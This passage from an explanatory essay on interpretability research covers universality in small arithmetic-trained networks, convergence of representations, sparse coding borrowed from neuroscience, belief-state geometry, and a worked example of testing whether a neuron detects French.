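The best laws found so far describe averages over many tokens, weights or neurons. Laws can also describe how many features of some kind a network has. For instance, Dravid and colleagues found that the number of neurons that match between two models follows a power law as the models grow. That law predicts roughly how many neurons will match, but someone still has to examine the models to find out which neurons match and what they respond to.

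Swapping two molecules of the same gas doesn't change its pressure. But if someone swapped the activations of a neuron for Colorado and a neuron for plural verbs, the model would start making mistakes, even though the layer's average activation would stay the same. An average can't show what a model has learned about Colorado, because calculating it discards which neuron had which activation.

A law might still predict some features from the training data. Cagnetta and colleagues used statistics of text to predict how quickly a model's loss would fall, and a more detailed theory might predict which features the model would learn first. Researchers would still have to look inside a particular model to find out where it stored those features and how it used them.

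## Small solved models and the hope that they generalise

Physics students start with the hydrogen atom because physicists can solve its equations exactly and much of what students learn from it carries over to heavier atoms. Very different systems can also behave alike. For instance, some fluids and magnets follow the same laws near a critical point, a phenomenon called universality. Simon and colleagues count both solvable cases and universal behaviour among the tools that their learning mechanics shares with physics.

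Explaining a tiny network completely helps us understand large ones only if networks tend to solve the same problem in the same way, an assumption known as universality. The toy model of superposition raised this issue for how networks store features, and small networks trained on arithmetic raise it for how networks compute.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, and on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7.

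The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It knew nothing about numbers in advance, since each of the 113 inputs was just a symbol with its own list of 128 values for training to adjust. The team trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It learned this method:

1. Choose a frequency *k* and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. Represent *a* as a point on a circle at the angle *wa*, by storing cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Do the same for *b*.
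2. Find the point for the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. Give every possible answer *c* the score
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)
4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

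For 100 + 20, the answer 7 makes *a* + *b* − *c* equal to 113, which is a whole number of turns around the circle at any frequency, so 7 always scores 1. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998, and a little noise could make the network choose it instead. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 8 gets about −2.

The evidence for this method is unusually good. The numbers representing the inputs varied almost entirely at six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights leading from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, but removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent.

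Individual neurons were fairly simple too. A formula with a single frequency explained at least 85 percent of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 neurons' activations with the values from their formulas, accuracy didn't change. These neurons would have been hard to label from their top examples, because a neuron that follows frequency 42 fires on pairs of numbers scattered across the whole table.

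### The delayed jump in accuracy

The network soon got every training example right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose quickly to almost 100 percent. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report this kind of delayed jump, which became known as "grokking".

The change looks like a phase transition, as if the network suddenly discovered the rule. Nanda and colleagues could check this because they knew which frequencies the finished network used. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only those frequencies, and how well those versions did on the training data with those frequencies removed.

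For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric method, while its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, drove this process because the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never grokked.

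So the sudden change in accuracy came from a gradual change inside the network. But the two measures only work for someone who already knows the final algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues still couldn't predict when a jump would happen.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, of MIT's physics department, proposed a more general explanation of grokking in *Omnigrok* (2022). Networks with large weights can fit their training data easily, but they do well on new data only when their weights are in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits the training data quickly but improves on new data only after its weights have shrunk. They used this idea to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from networks trained on arithmetic.

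Grokking can happen with language data, but that doesn't show that it happens when companies train language models, which usually see far more data and repeat it far less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to large-scale training. A looser version of the pattern does seem to carry over. In one study, attention patterns that track grammar formed before a model improved on a grammar test. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, just before it rose.

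### A different algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Nanda's method, which they called the Clock, requires multiplying values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention to treat every input equally, the network still arranged the numbers in circles and learned to add, but by a different method, which they called the Pizza.

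The Pizza method averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, these pairs all add up to 8:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 4 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 9 and 11 | 10 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | none | 0 |

The midpoints for pairs that add to 8 all lie on the line from 4 o'clock to 10 o'clock, and every other sum has its own line. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the sum, since twice 4 is 8 and twice 10 is 20, which is also 8 on a clock. The network can approximate this doubling using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

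But the method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then at the centre whatever the sum. This shows up in the scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The network gave the right answer for only a third of pairs with that circle alone, but for 91 percent with three circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

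The team then varied how much the attention could depend on the input. The networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither method. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. These figures depend on a strict definition of a circle and include many networks with unusually weak attention. Even so, a researcher who had studied only one network could easily have mistaken its method for the way transformers add.

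### The same family, different members

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested universality on a wider set of tasks based on mathematical groups. In a group, doing one operation and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the group. Additions modulo 113 form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. The team trained networks to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row.

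Mathematicians can represent each operation in a group as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. If ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*, the networks appeared to compute ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) and then score each possible answer *c* by:

tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*<sup>−1</sup>))

Here tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and *c*<sup>−1</sup> is the operation that undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the three operations then cancel. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes the trigonometric method.

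Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices. For shuffles, the simplest set records only whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which narrows 120 possible answers to 60. Another set uses four-by-four matrices and is enough on its own to identify the answer.

Across seven groups and two architectures, every network the team examined used this general method. But the sets of matrices varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In 50 runs on five-card shuffles, most networks learned two sets, usually the two just described, but some learned different sets, or more than two. The networks didn't always learn the simpler sets over the more complex ones, and the order in which they learned the sets also varied.

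Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence that networks share general principles (weak universality) but not the same features and circuits (strong universality). They still hope for a list of the features that networks can learn for a task, something like a periodic table.

The Pizza result means that researchers may learn the wrong algorithm for a large model if they study a small one with a slightly different architecture. The result on groups means that even a well-chosen small model may show only which algorithms are possible, and researchers still have to find out which of them the large model uses.

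### How alike two algorithms are

Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how abstractly the algorithm is described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the exact theorem, you can add modulo 15 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. For 14 + 9, the remainders are 2 and 3, and 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 with both. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so the networks use groups of numbers that are only roughly evenly spaced.

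This description covers more networks but gives less detail about each. It explains why several frequencies narrow down the answer, but it doesn't predict that a Pizza network will do poorly on opposite numbers. Someone looking for a model's likely mistakes would need the more detailed description.

Sometimes an algorithm seems unfamiliar only because researchers are using the wrong axes. Networks that multiply modulo a prime appeared to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer multiplying modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies when researchers analyse it with the numbers in a different order.

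The trick works like a table of logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, add their positions in this list (2 + 3 = 5) and look up the fifth number, which is 5, the value of 2 × 6 modulo 7. The solved case did generalise here, because the network had turned multiplication into addition on a circle.

### Arithmetic in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. These models had learned from ordinary text and were adding whole numbers below 100 without a modulus.

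All three models represented a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 encodes the last digit. To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers gave it one sum and replaced the first number's activation with the one from another sum. At the best layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Copying in only the part that fitted the helix raised it by 7.21, while copying in as many principal components as the helix has dimensions raised it by 6.13.

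Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J's MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turned the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, but they couldn't isolate the trigonometric calculation itself. This gap is significant because the Pizza method also starts with numbers on circles and ends with their sum on a circle. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the models use circles for addition than that they use the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama.

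A circle can also suggest the wrong calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The calculation uses circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, as ordinary addition does, rather than every 12. Because the model represents the months in a circle, it would be natural to guess that it moves halfway round that circle. The model does have something like the mechanism from the small networks, but not in the circle of months, where people would be led to look for it.

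Repeating patterns may not reflect any calculation at all. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in simple word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. (People presumably write round numbers more often.)

They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored about 0 even though its pattern with a period of 10 was stronger. The pattern shows only that numbers ending in different digits have different embeddings *on average*. If embeddings of numbers with the same last digit also vary widely, the groups overlap and the classifier can't separate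 them.

In the transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the repeating pattern was the first evidence for the algorithm, but most of the evidence came from the weights and ablations. Anyone who finds the same pattern in a large model still has to examine the weights and run ablations to establish which algorithm the model uses.

There is less evidence about commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to an online review of the paper, the model adds with features that resemble entries in a lookup table. One such feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and makes answers that end in 5 more likely.

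This description may be compatible with the trigonometric one, though the two sound different. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with a sparse dictionary, and sparse dictionaries tend to divide a continuous curve into separate pieces, as they did with the curve that represents the number of characters in a line. A dictionary might likewise represent a calculation on a circle as a table. Deciding between the two descriptions would take an experiment on the original activations.

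Simpler mechanisms may carry over more reliably. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads developed similarly across random seeds, and appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models. Their position in the network was less consistent. Researchers could therefore use a small Pythia model to predict that a larger one will have such a head, but not exactly where.

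### Do representations converge?

Universality could also hold for how models represent things, even if they compute in different ways. Some individual neurons, called *Rosetta Neurons*, do respond alike in separately trained models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes a broader claim, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The reasoning is that pictures and text both reflect the same world, so better models of either should come to represent that world alike.

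Researchers compare a vision model with a language model by looking at how each arranges the same items, because they can't compare the two neuron by neuron. In one measure, mutual nearest neighbours, they find the ten photographs that the vision model represents most similarly to a given photograph, and the ten captions that the language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If seven of the ten match, the score is 0.7. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the overall arrangement of all the items. Both kinds of measure had seemed to show that more capable language models were more similar to vision models.

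*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more similar than they are. When models have many dimensions and are compared on a limited number of test items, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated data. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 24-layer models have 576, so deeper models have more chances of a good match by luck.

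To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, repeated the whole search many times, and found the score τ that shuffled data exceeded only about 5 percent of the time. The corrected score is:

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

If the original score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. The team applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each kind of similarity followed the language models' ability.

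| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another overall measure | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or even the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence for a shared model of reality, but much weaker evidence than the original figure.

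*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the correction but disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. The nearest-neighbour measure depends only on which items are close, while the overall measures also depend on how close they are. To separate these, the researchers linked all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links that two models had in common. This measure covers the whole arrangement but leaves out distances. It still rose with ability after the correction. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend faded, and the same happened with nearest neighbours.

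The evidence therefore suggests that models converge on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole arrangement, but much less on exact geometry. Even a match in those relationships wouldn't show that two models compute in the same way. A Clock network and a Pizza network with the same frequencies would place the same numbers next to each other but add them differently. Conversely, two Clock networks with different frequencies would use the same algorithm but often place different numbers next to each other.

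## Methods that carried over, and checks on those that might not

Neuroscience and physics also gave interpretability some of its most useful methods. Sparse autoencoders, for example, come from a theory of vision.

### Edge detectors from photographs

By the 1990s, neuroscientists had long known that many cells at the first stage of the visual cortex respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and width, but they didn't agree on why. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested the idea that the brain represents each scene with only a few active cells out of many.

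They treated a small patch of a photograph, *I*, as a sum of patterns φ<sub>*i*</sub>, each multiplied by a coefficient *a*<sub>*i*</sub>. A computer then searched for the patterns that minimise (leaving out a scaling constant):

*E* = Σ(*I* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>φ<sub>*i*</sub>)² + λΣ<sub>*i*</sub> *S*(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch, summed over its pixels. The second penalises spreading activity over many coefficients. One version used *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). Two coefficients of 1 then give a total penalty of 1.39, while a single coefficient of √2, which has the same total squared activity, gives 1.10.

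The photographs were ten outdoor scenes from the American northwest, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Nearly all of the 192 resulting patterns were small edges or bars at various positions, angles and scales, although the formula has no term for edges. Neuroscientists had already recorded the cells, so this wasn't strictly a prediction. The match was also only rough, because the patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for real cells.

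Two checks make the result more convincing. Olshausen and Field built artificial images out of known patterns, and their method recovered those patterns. Principal components also compress images well, but most of them looked nothing like the patterns the cells respond to, so the edges came from requiring sparseness and not from compression in general. But the theory didn't explain why some of these cells prefer movement in one direction, or what cells at later stages do.

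A sparse autoencoder minimises almost the same formula, with a layer's activations in place of the photograph. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) also studied the case that matters for superposition, where there are more patterns than dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites that paper as a source of its technique. The influence of neuroscience is much clearer here than for CLIP's neurons, which seem to have been compared with brain cells only after they were discovered.

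Researchers applied sparse coding to language well before 2023. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study that converted word vectors into sparse codes and tested how easily people could interpret each dimension. The interpretability score rose from 46 to 92 percent.

### What had to change

Classic dictionary learning methods search for the best coefficients separately for each input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried that such a search might be powerful enough to find features that the network itself could not read. They preferred a sparse autoencoder partly because its encoder works in a single step, much like an MLP layer.

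They had also tried copying the brain more literally, by training networks in which few neurons were active at once. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, so sparseness helped with analysing a network but not with building a readable one. They explain why the neurons stayed polysemantic using a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features.

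The borrowed method still needed controls, because features from a transformer with random weights can score highly on automated labelling. Bricken and colleagues found this, as did Gerasimov and colleagues later with GPT-2. The median score was even higher for the random transformer's features than for the trained transformer's, because many of them responded to a single token, which is easy to describe.

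### Population geometry

Neuroscientists who gave up on finding one cell per concept began to treat the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in space, and to study how the points for different stimuli are arranged. This approach, called population geometry, is among the methods that Zhonghao He and colleagues recommend to interpretability researchers.

Geometry suits neural networks because the distances between activations don't depend on the neuron basis. If two inputs produce the activations (3, 4) and (0, 0), the points stay 5 apart under any rotation of the axes. Neuroscientists also used geometry to compare systems with no neurons in common, and studies of whether vision and language models converge rely on the same idea.

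Klindt and colleagues added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the model's activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples supported the pattern, while adding the pictures' pixels didn't work. This suggests that the model represents the two things along directions that combine by addition, whichever neurons are involved.

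### Predicting a shape before looking for it

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted the shape that a transformer's activations would form before looking for it, whereas in most studies of geometry researchers find a shape and then explain it. The team calculated the shape using computational mechanics, a theory that physicists first developed to study the limits of predicting chaotic systems.

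Suppose a source repeats three steps: write 0, write 1, write a random digit. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know which step comes next, but can work out the probabilities. A 1 is twice as likely to have come from the second step, which always writes 1, as from the third, which does so half the time. The general rule is:

η′ = η*T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> / (η*T*<sup>(*x*)</sup>**1**)

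Here η is the list of probabilities, called a belief state, and *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> gives the probability of making each move between steps and writing the token *x*. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Digits seen so far | Next step is "write 0" | Next step is "write 1" | Next step is "random" | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
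| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next digit is equally uncertain. But the digit after that has a one in four chance of being 0 in the first case and is certain to be 0 in the second. A model that kept track only of the next digit would lose this information.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one source with three hidden states, the theory predicts that these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from this source and found the fractal in its 64-dimensional activations, using linear regression to locate the plane that best matched the predicted points.

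"Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" used linear regression to find a fractal of belief states in a transformer's activations. Regression can sometimes produce a pattern that isn't in the data, so the paper includes checks for this. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the inputs still produced the fractal on the other 80 percent. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a single point. The fractal also emerged gradually as the model trained.

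A second source was a harder test of the theory because many of its 36 belief states predict the same next token. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) and followed differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² of 0.31). The pattern appeared only when the team combined activations from all layers. Combining layers gives the regression more inputs, which can improve the fit, but the fit also improved as the model's predictions did, and extra inputs alone wouldn't explain that.

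The mathematics didn't guarantee this result, since someone else built a transformer by hand that handles the second source perfectly without representing belief states linearly. However, the sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, the belief states would need more dimensions than a model has, so the model would have to compress them in a way the theory doesn't yet specify. The team also didn't change any activations, so they showed that the belief states are present but not that the model uses them to update its predictions.

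### The renormalization proposal

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to borrow something more ambitious from physics: renormalization, a family of methods for working out which details of a system matter at a larger scale. In a material made of many tiny magnets, for example, a physicist might replace each block of nine with one magnet that points the way most of them do, work out how strongly the blocks affect one another, and repeat. If one quantity doubles at each step and another halves, then after ten steps the first is about a thousand times larger and the second about a thousand times smaller. The physicist can then ignore the second and estimate how much error that causes.

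Greenspan and colleagues hope to do the same with a network's features. They point out that larger sparse autoencoders split a "scientist" feature into features for Einstein, Turing and others, which looks like increasing the resolution. They most want a guarantee that no change to the ignored details could alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount, which an average error can't provide.

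So far this is a plan without results. It leaves two things for future work: a toy model, which would play the role that the toy model of superposition played for sparse autoencoders, and a general tool based on that model. The main obstacle is defining "nearby" and "larger scale" for a network. These terms have obvious meanings for magnets because magnets have positions. In a network, scale could be defined in many ways, such as by the length of the context or the size of a dictionary, and nobody knows which definition, if any, matches how the network computes.

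Even in physics, some quantities shrink at every renormalization step and still affect large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list this among the ways their approach could fail, and it may be the most serious one for safety. They don't claim that networks meet the strict conditions for renormalization, and they expect firm guarantees to come first in toy models. Their proposal doesn't yet make a prediction as precise as that of Shai and colleagues, whose theory specified where each point should be, so a transformer could have failed to match it.

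### Turning an intuition into a hypothesis

The methods that carried over mostly kept the mathematics and dropped the original claims about individual neurons. Sparse coding represents each input with a few active patterns, which don't have to be single neurons. Belief-state theory predicts a geometric shape in the network's activations without specifying which neurons form it. "One neuron, one concept" was a claim about individual neurons, and researchers often adopted it without deciding what evidence would count against it.

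Leavitt and Morcos use the bell curve to show how easily intuition can fail. In many dimensions, a point's distance from the centre is roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly all points lie in a thin shell about 100 units from the centre. People expect them to lie near the middle because most values do in one dimension.

Another warning concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Many methods for making these maps produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. In one study, seeing the maps didn't help people predict what a network would answer.

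Leavitt and Morcos recommend starting with a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, and they improve one in stages:

| Version | Claim | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | They could exist without mattering |
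| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower it | Names an experiment and a result |
| Strong | Removing a curve neuron should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity; if the network relies more on directions, removing a curve direction should hurt more | Pits two explanations against each other |

The strong version still has a flaw. A single neuron is itself a direction, so if researchers search all directions for the one whose removal does the most damage, removing it will do at least as much damage as removing any single neuron, and almost always slightly more. A fair test would choose the direction on one set of images and measure the damage on another.

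### From a finding to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues proposed a broader set of principles after comparing mistakes in neuroscience and interpretability. The first is that every result depends on how researchers measured it. For instance, activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input.

The first principle is to treat the choice of what to explain as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a meaningful neuron should check whether the other neurons carry the same information, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons could account for it.

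Another step is to separate information that is present in a system from information the system uses. Researchers can tell what category of thing a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it.

A part that the system uses may still not do what its label suggests, so Hu and colleagues also separate causal relevance from causal role. If ablating a part impairs the system, the part is causally relevant. To find its role, researchers have to state the operation they think it performs and predict what should change, where, and what should stay the same.

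A region of the mouse brain that prepares movements illustrates how the roles of different parts fit together. After researchers briefly silenced this region in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal. After they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity didn't recover in time for the movement. The comparison showed that each side can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

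Researchers should look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models. If the neurons change but the algorithm doesn't, the algorithm is probably the better level of explanation.

These principles are advice, and Hu and colleagues didn't test whether researchers who follow them make fewer mistakes. The principles also don't include thresholds, such as how much damage makes a part count as causally relevant.

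### The French neuron

In a hypothetical example, a newcomer studying a small language model finds a neuron, one of 2,000 in its layer, whose twenty strongest activations all occur in French text. Before going further, the newcomer writes down a falsifiable hypothesis that the neuron responds to French and that the model needs it to predict French but not other languages.

The newcomer runs a million tokens, 5 percent of them French, through the model and tallies which tokens appear at each level across the full activation range.

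| Activation | Tokens | Share that are French |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 2,000 | 98% |
| 3 to 6 | 8,000 | 80% |
| 0.5 to 3 | 40,000 | 30% |
| Below 0.5 | 950,000 | 3% |

A strong activation nearly always means French. But the bottom row contains about 58 percent of all the French tokens, so the neuron misses most French, and many of its weaker activations are on Spanish and Italian. These figures support "strong activations indicate French" but not "this neuron detects French". They would have supported the original label if the weaker activations had also been mostly on French and the bottom row had contained almost no French.

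**Random directions.** Of the 10,000 tokens that activate the neuron most strongly, 84 percent are French. The newcomer picked this neuron from 2,000, so the fair comparison is with the best of 2,000 random directions, which reaches 41 percent. The search alone therefore doesn't explain the neuron's score. If the random directions had done as well, the label "French" would have described the text more than the neuron. A direction trained to detect French reaches 99 percent on new text, so the layer contains much more information about French than this neuron does.

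The newcomer ablates the neuron by fixing it at its average value, and measures how much the model's loss rises. The newcomer then repeats this with 100 control neurons from the same layer that are about equally active.

| Neuron removed | French | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "French neuron" | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Average of the other neurons | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Removing the neuron did the most damage in French, so the model uses it mainly for French. Equal damage in all three languages would have pointed to a general function. No damage would have meant either that the model doesn't use the neuron or that other parts make up for its loss.

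This result still doesn't reveal the neuron's role. If its role is to mark the text as French for later layers, switching it on during an English sentence should make all kinds of French words more likely. When the newcomer tries this, only "le", "la" and "les" become more likely. The damage from the ablation also falls almost entirely on these articles. If they make up a tenth of French tokens, the average rise of 0.040 is a rise of about 0.4 on each article. The neuron's link to articles explains why it was inactive on most French text, so the newcomer changes the label to "a French article comes next".

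**Redundancy.** Five other neurons have similar activations. Removing those five raises the loss on French by 0.05, but removing all six raises it by 0.20, more than twice the 0.09 expected if the separate effects simply added up. Removing six random neurons raises it by 0.02. The six neurons apparently compensate for one another, so the newcomer can't call any one of them *the* neuron for French articles. A rise of 0.09 would have meant that each was making its own contribution. A backup that is normally inactive wouldn't show up in this search, so the newcomer also checks which later neurons become more active after the ablation.

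All the text so far came from an encyclopedia, so the newcomer also tests the neuron on film subtitles. Its strongest activations still mostly come just before French articles, so the label isn't specific to encyclopedias. If they had come before characters' names, the newcomer would have had the same problem as the researchers who found a different pattern for one BERT neuron in each collection of text.

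The newcomer trains the same model again from different random weights. No neuron in the new model closely matches the original neuron, but a group of nine does the same job, and removing them causes the same kind of damage. This is evidence, though from only two runs, that models trained this way learn to predict French articles using a small group of neurons. Which neurons they use, and how many, probably varies by chance between training runs. A close match would have supported a claim about the neuron itself. If the second model had lacked such a group, the finding would have applied only to the first.

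### What the checks can't settle

The checks can't distinguish between two labels that agree on all the text tested. If the million tokens contain no Occitan, a language of southern France that also uses "la", the neuron might respond to Occitan articles too without the checks showing it. The newcomer can test Occitan after thinking of it, but any alternatives nobody has thought of will remain untested.

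The newcomer has also explained only the last step. Earlier layers send the six neurons the information that an article should come next, and the newcomer hasn't shown how those layers compute it. Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism in a model is at most a hypothesis about anything outside that model, so the six neurons aren't evidence about how people process French.

Rare behaviour is the hardest problem. If the newcomer examines a million randomly chosen tokens and never sees the neuron do anything else, they can be about 95 percent confident that any other use occurs on fewer than three tokens in a million. If the model then produces a trillion tokens, the neuron could still do something else almost three million times.
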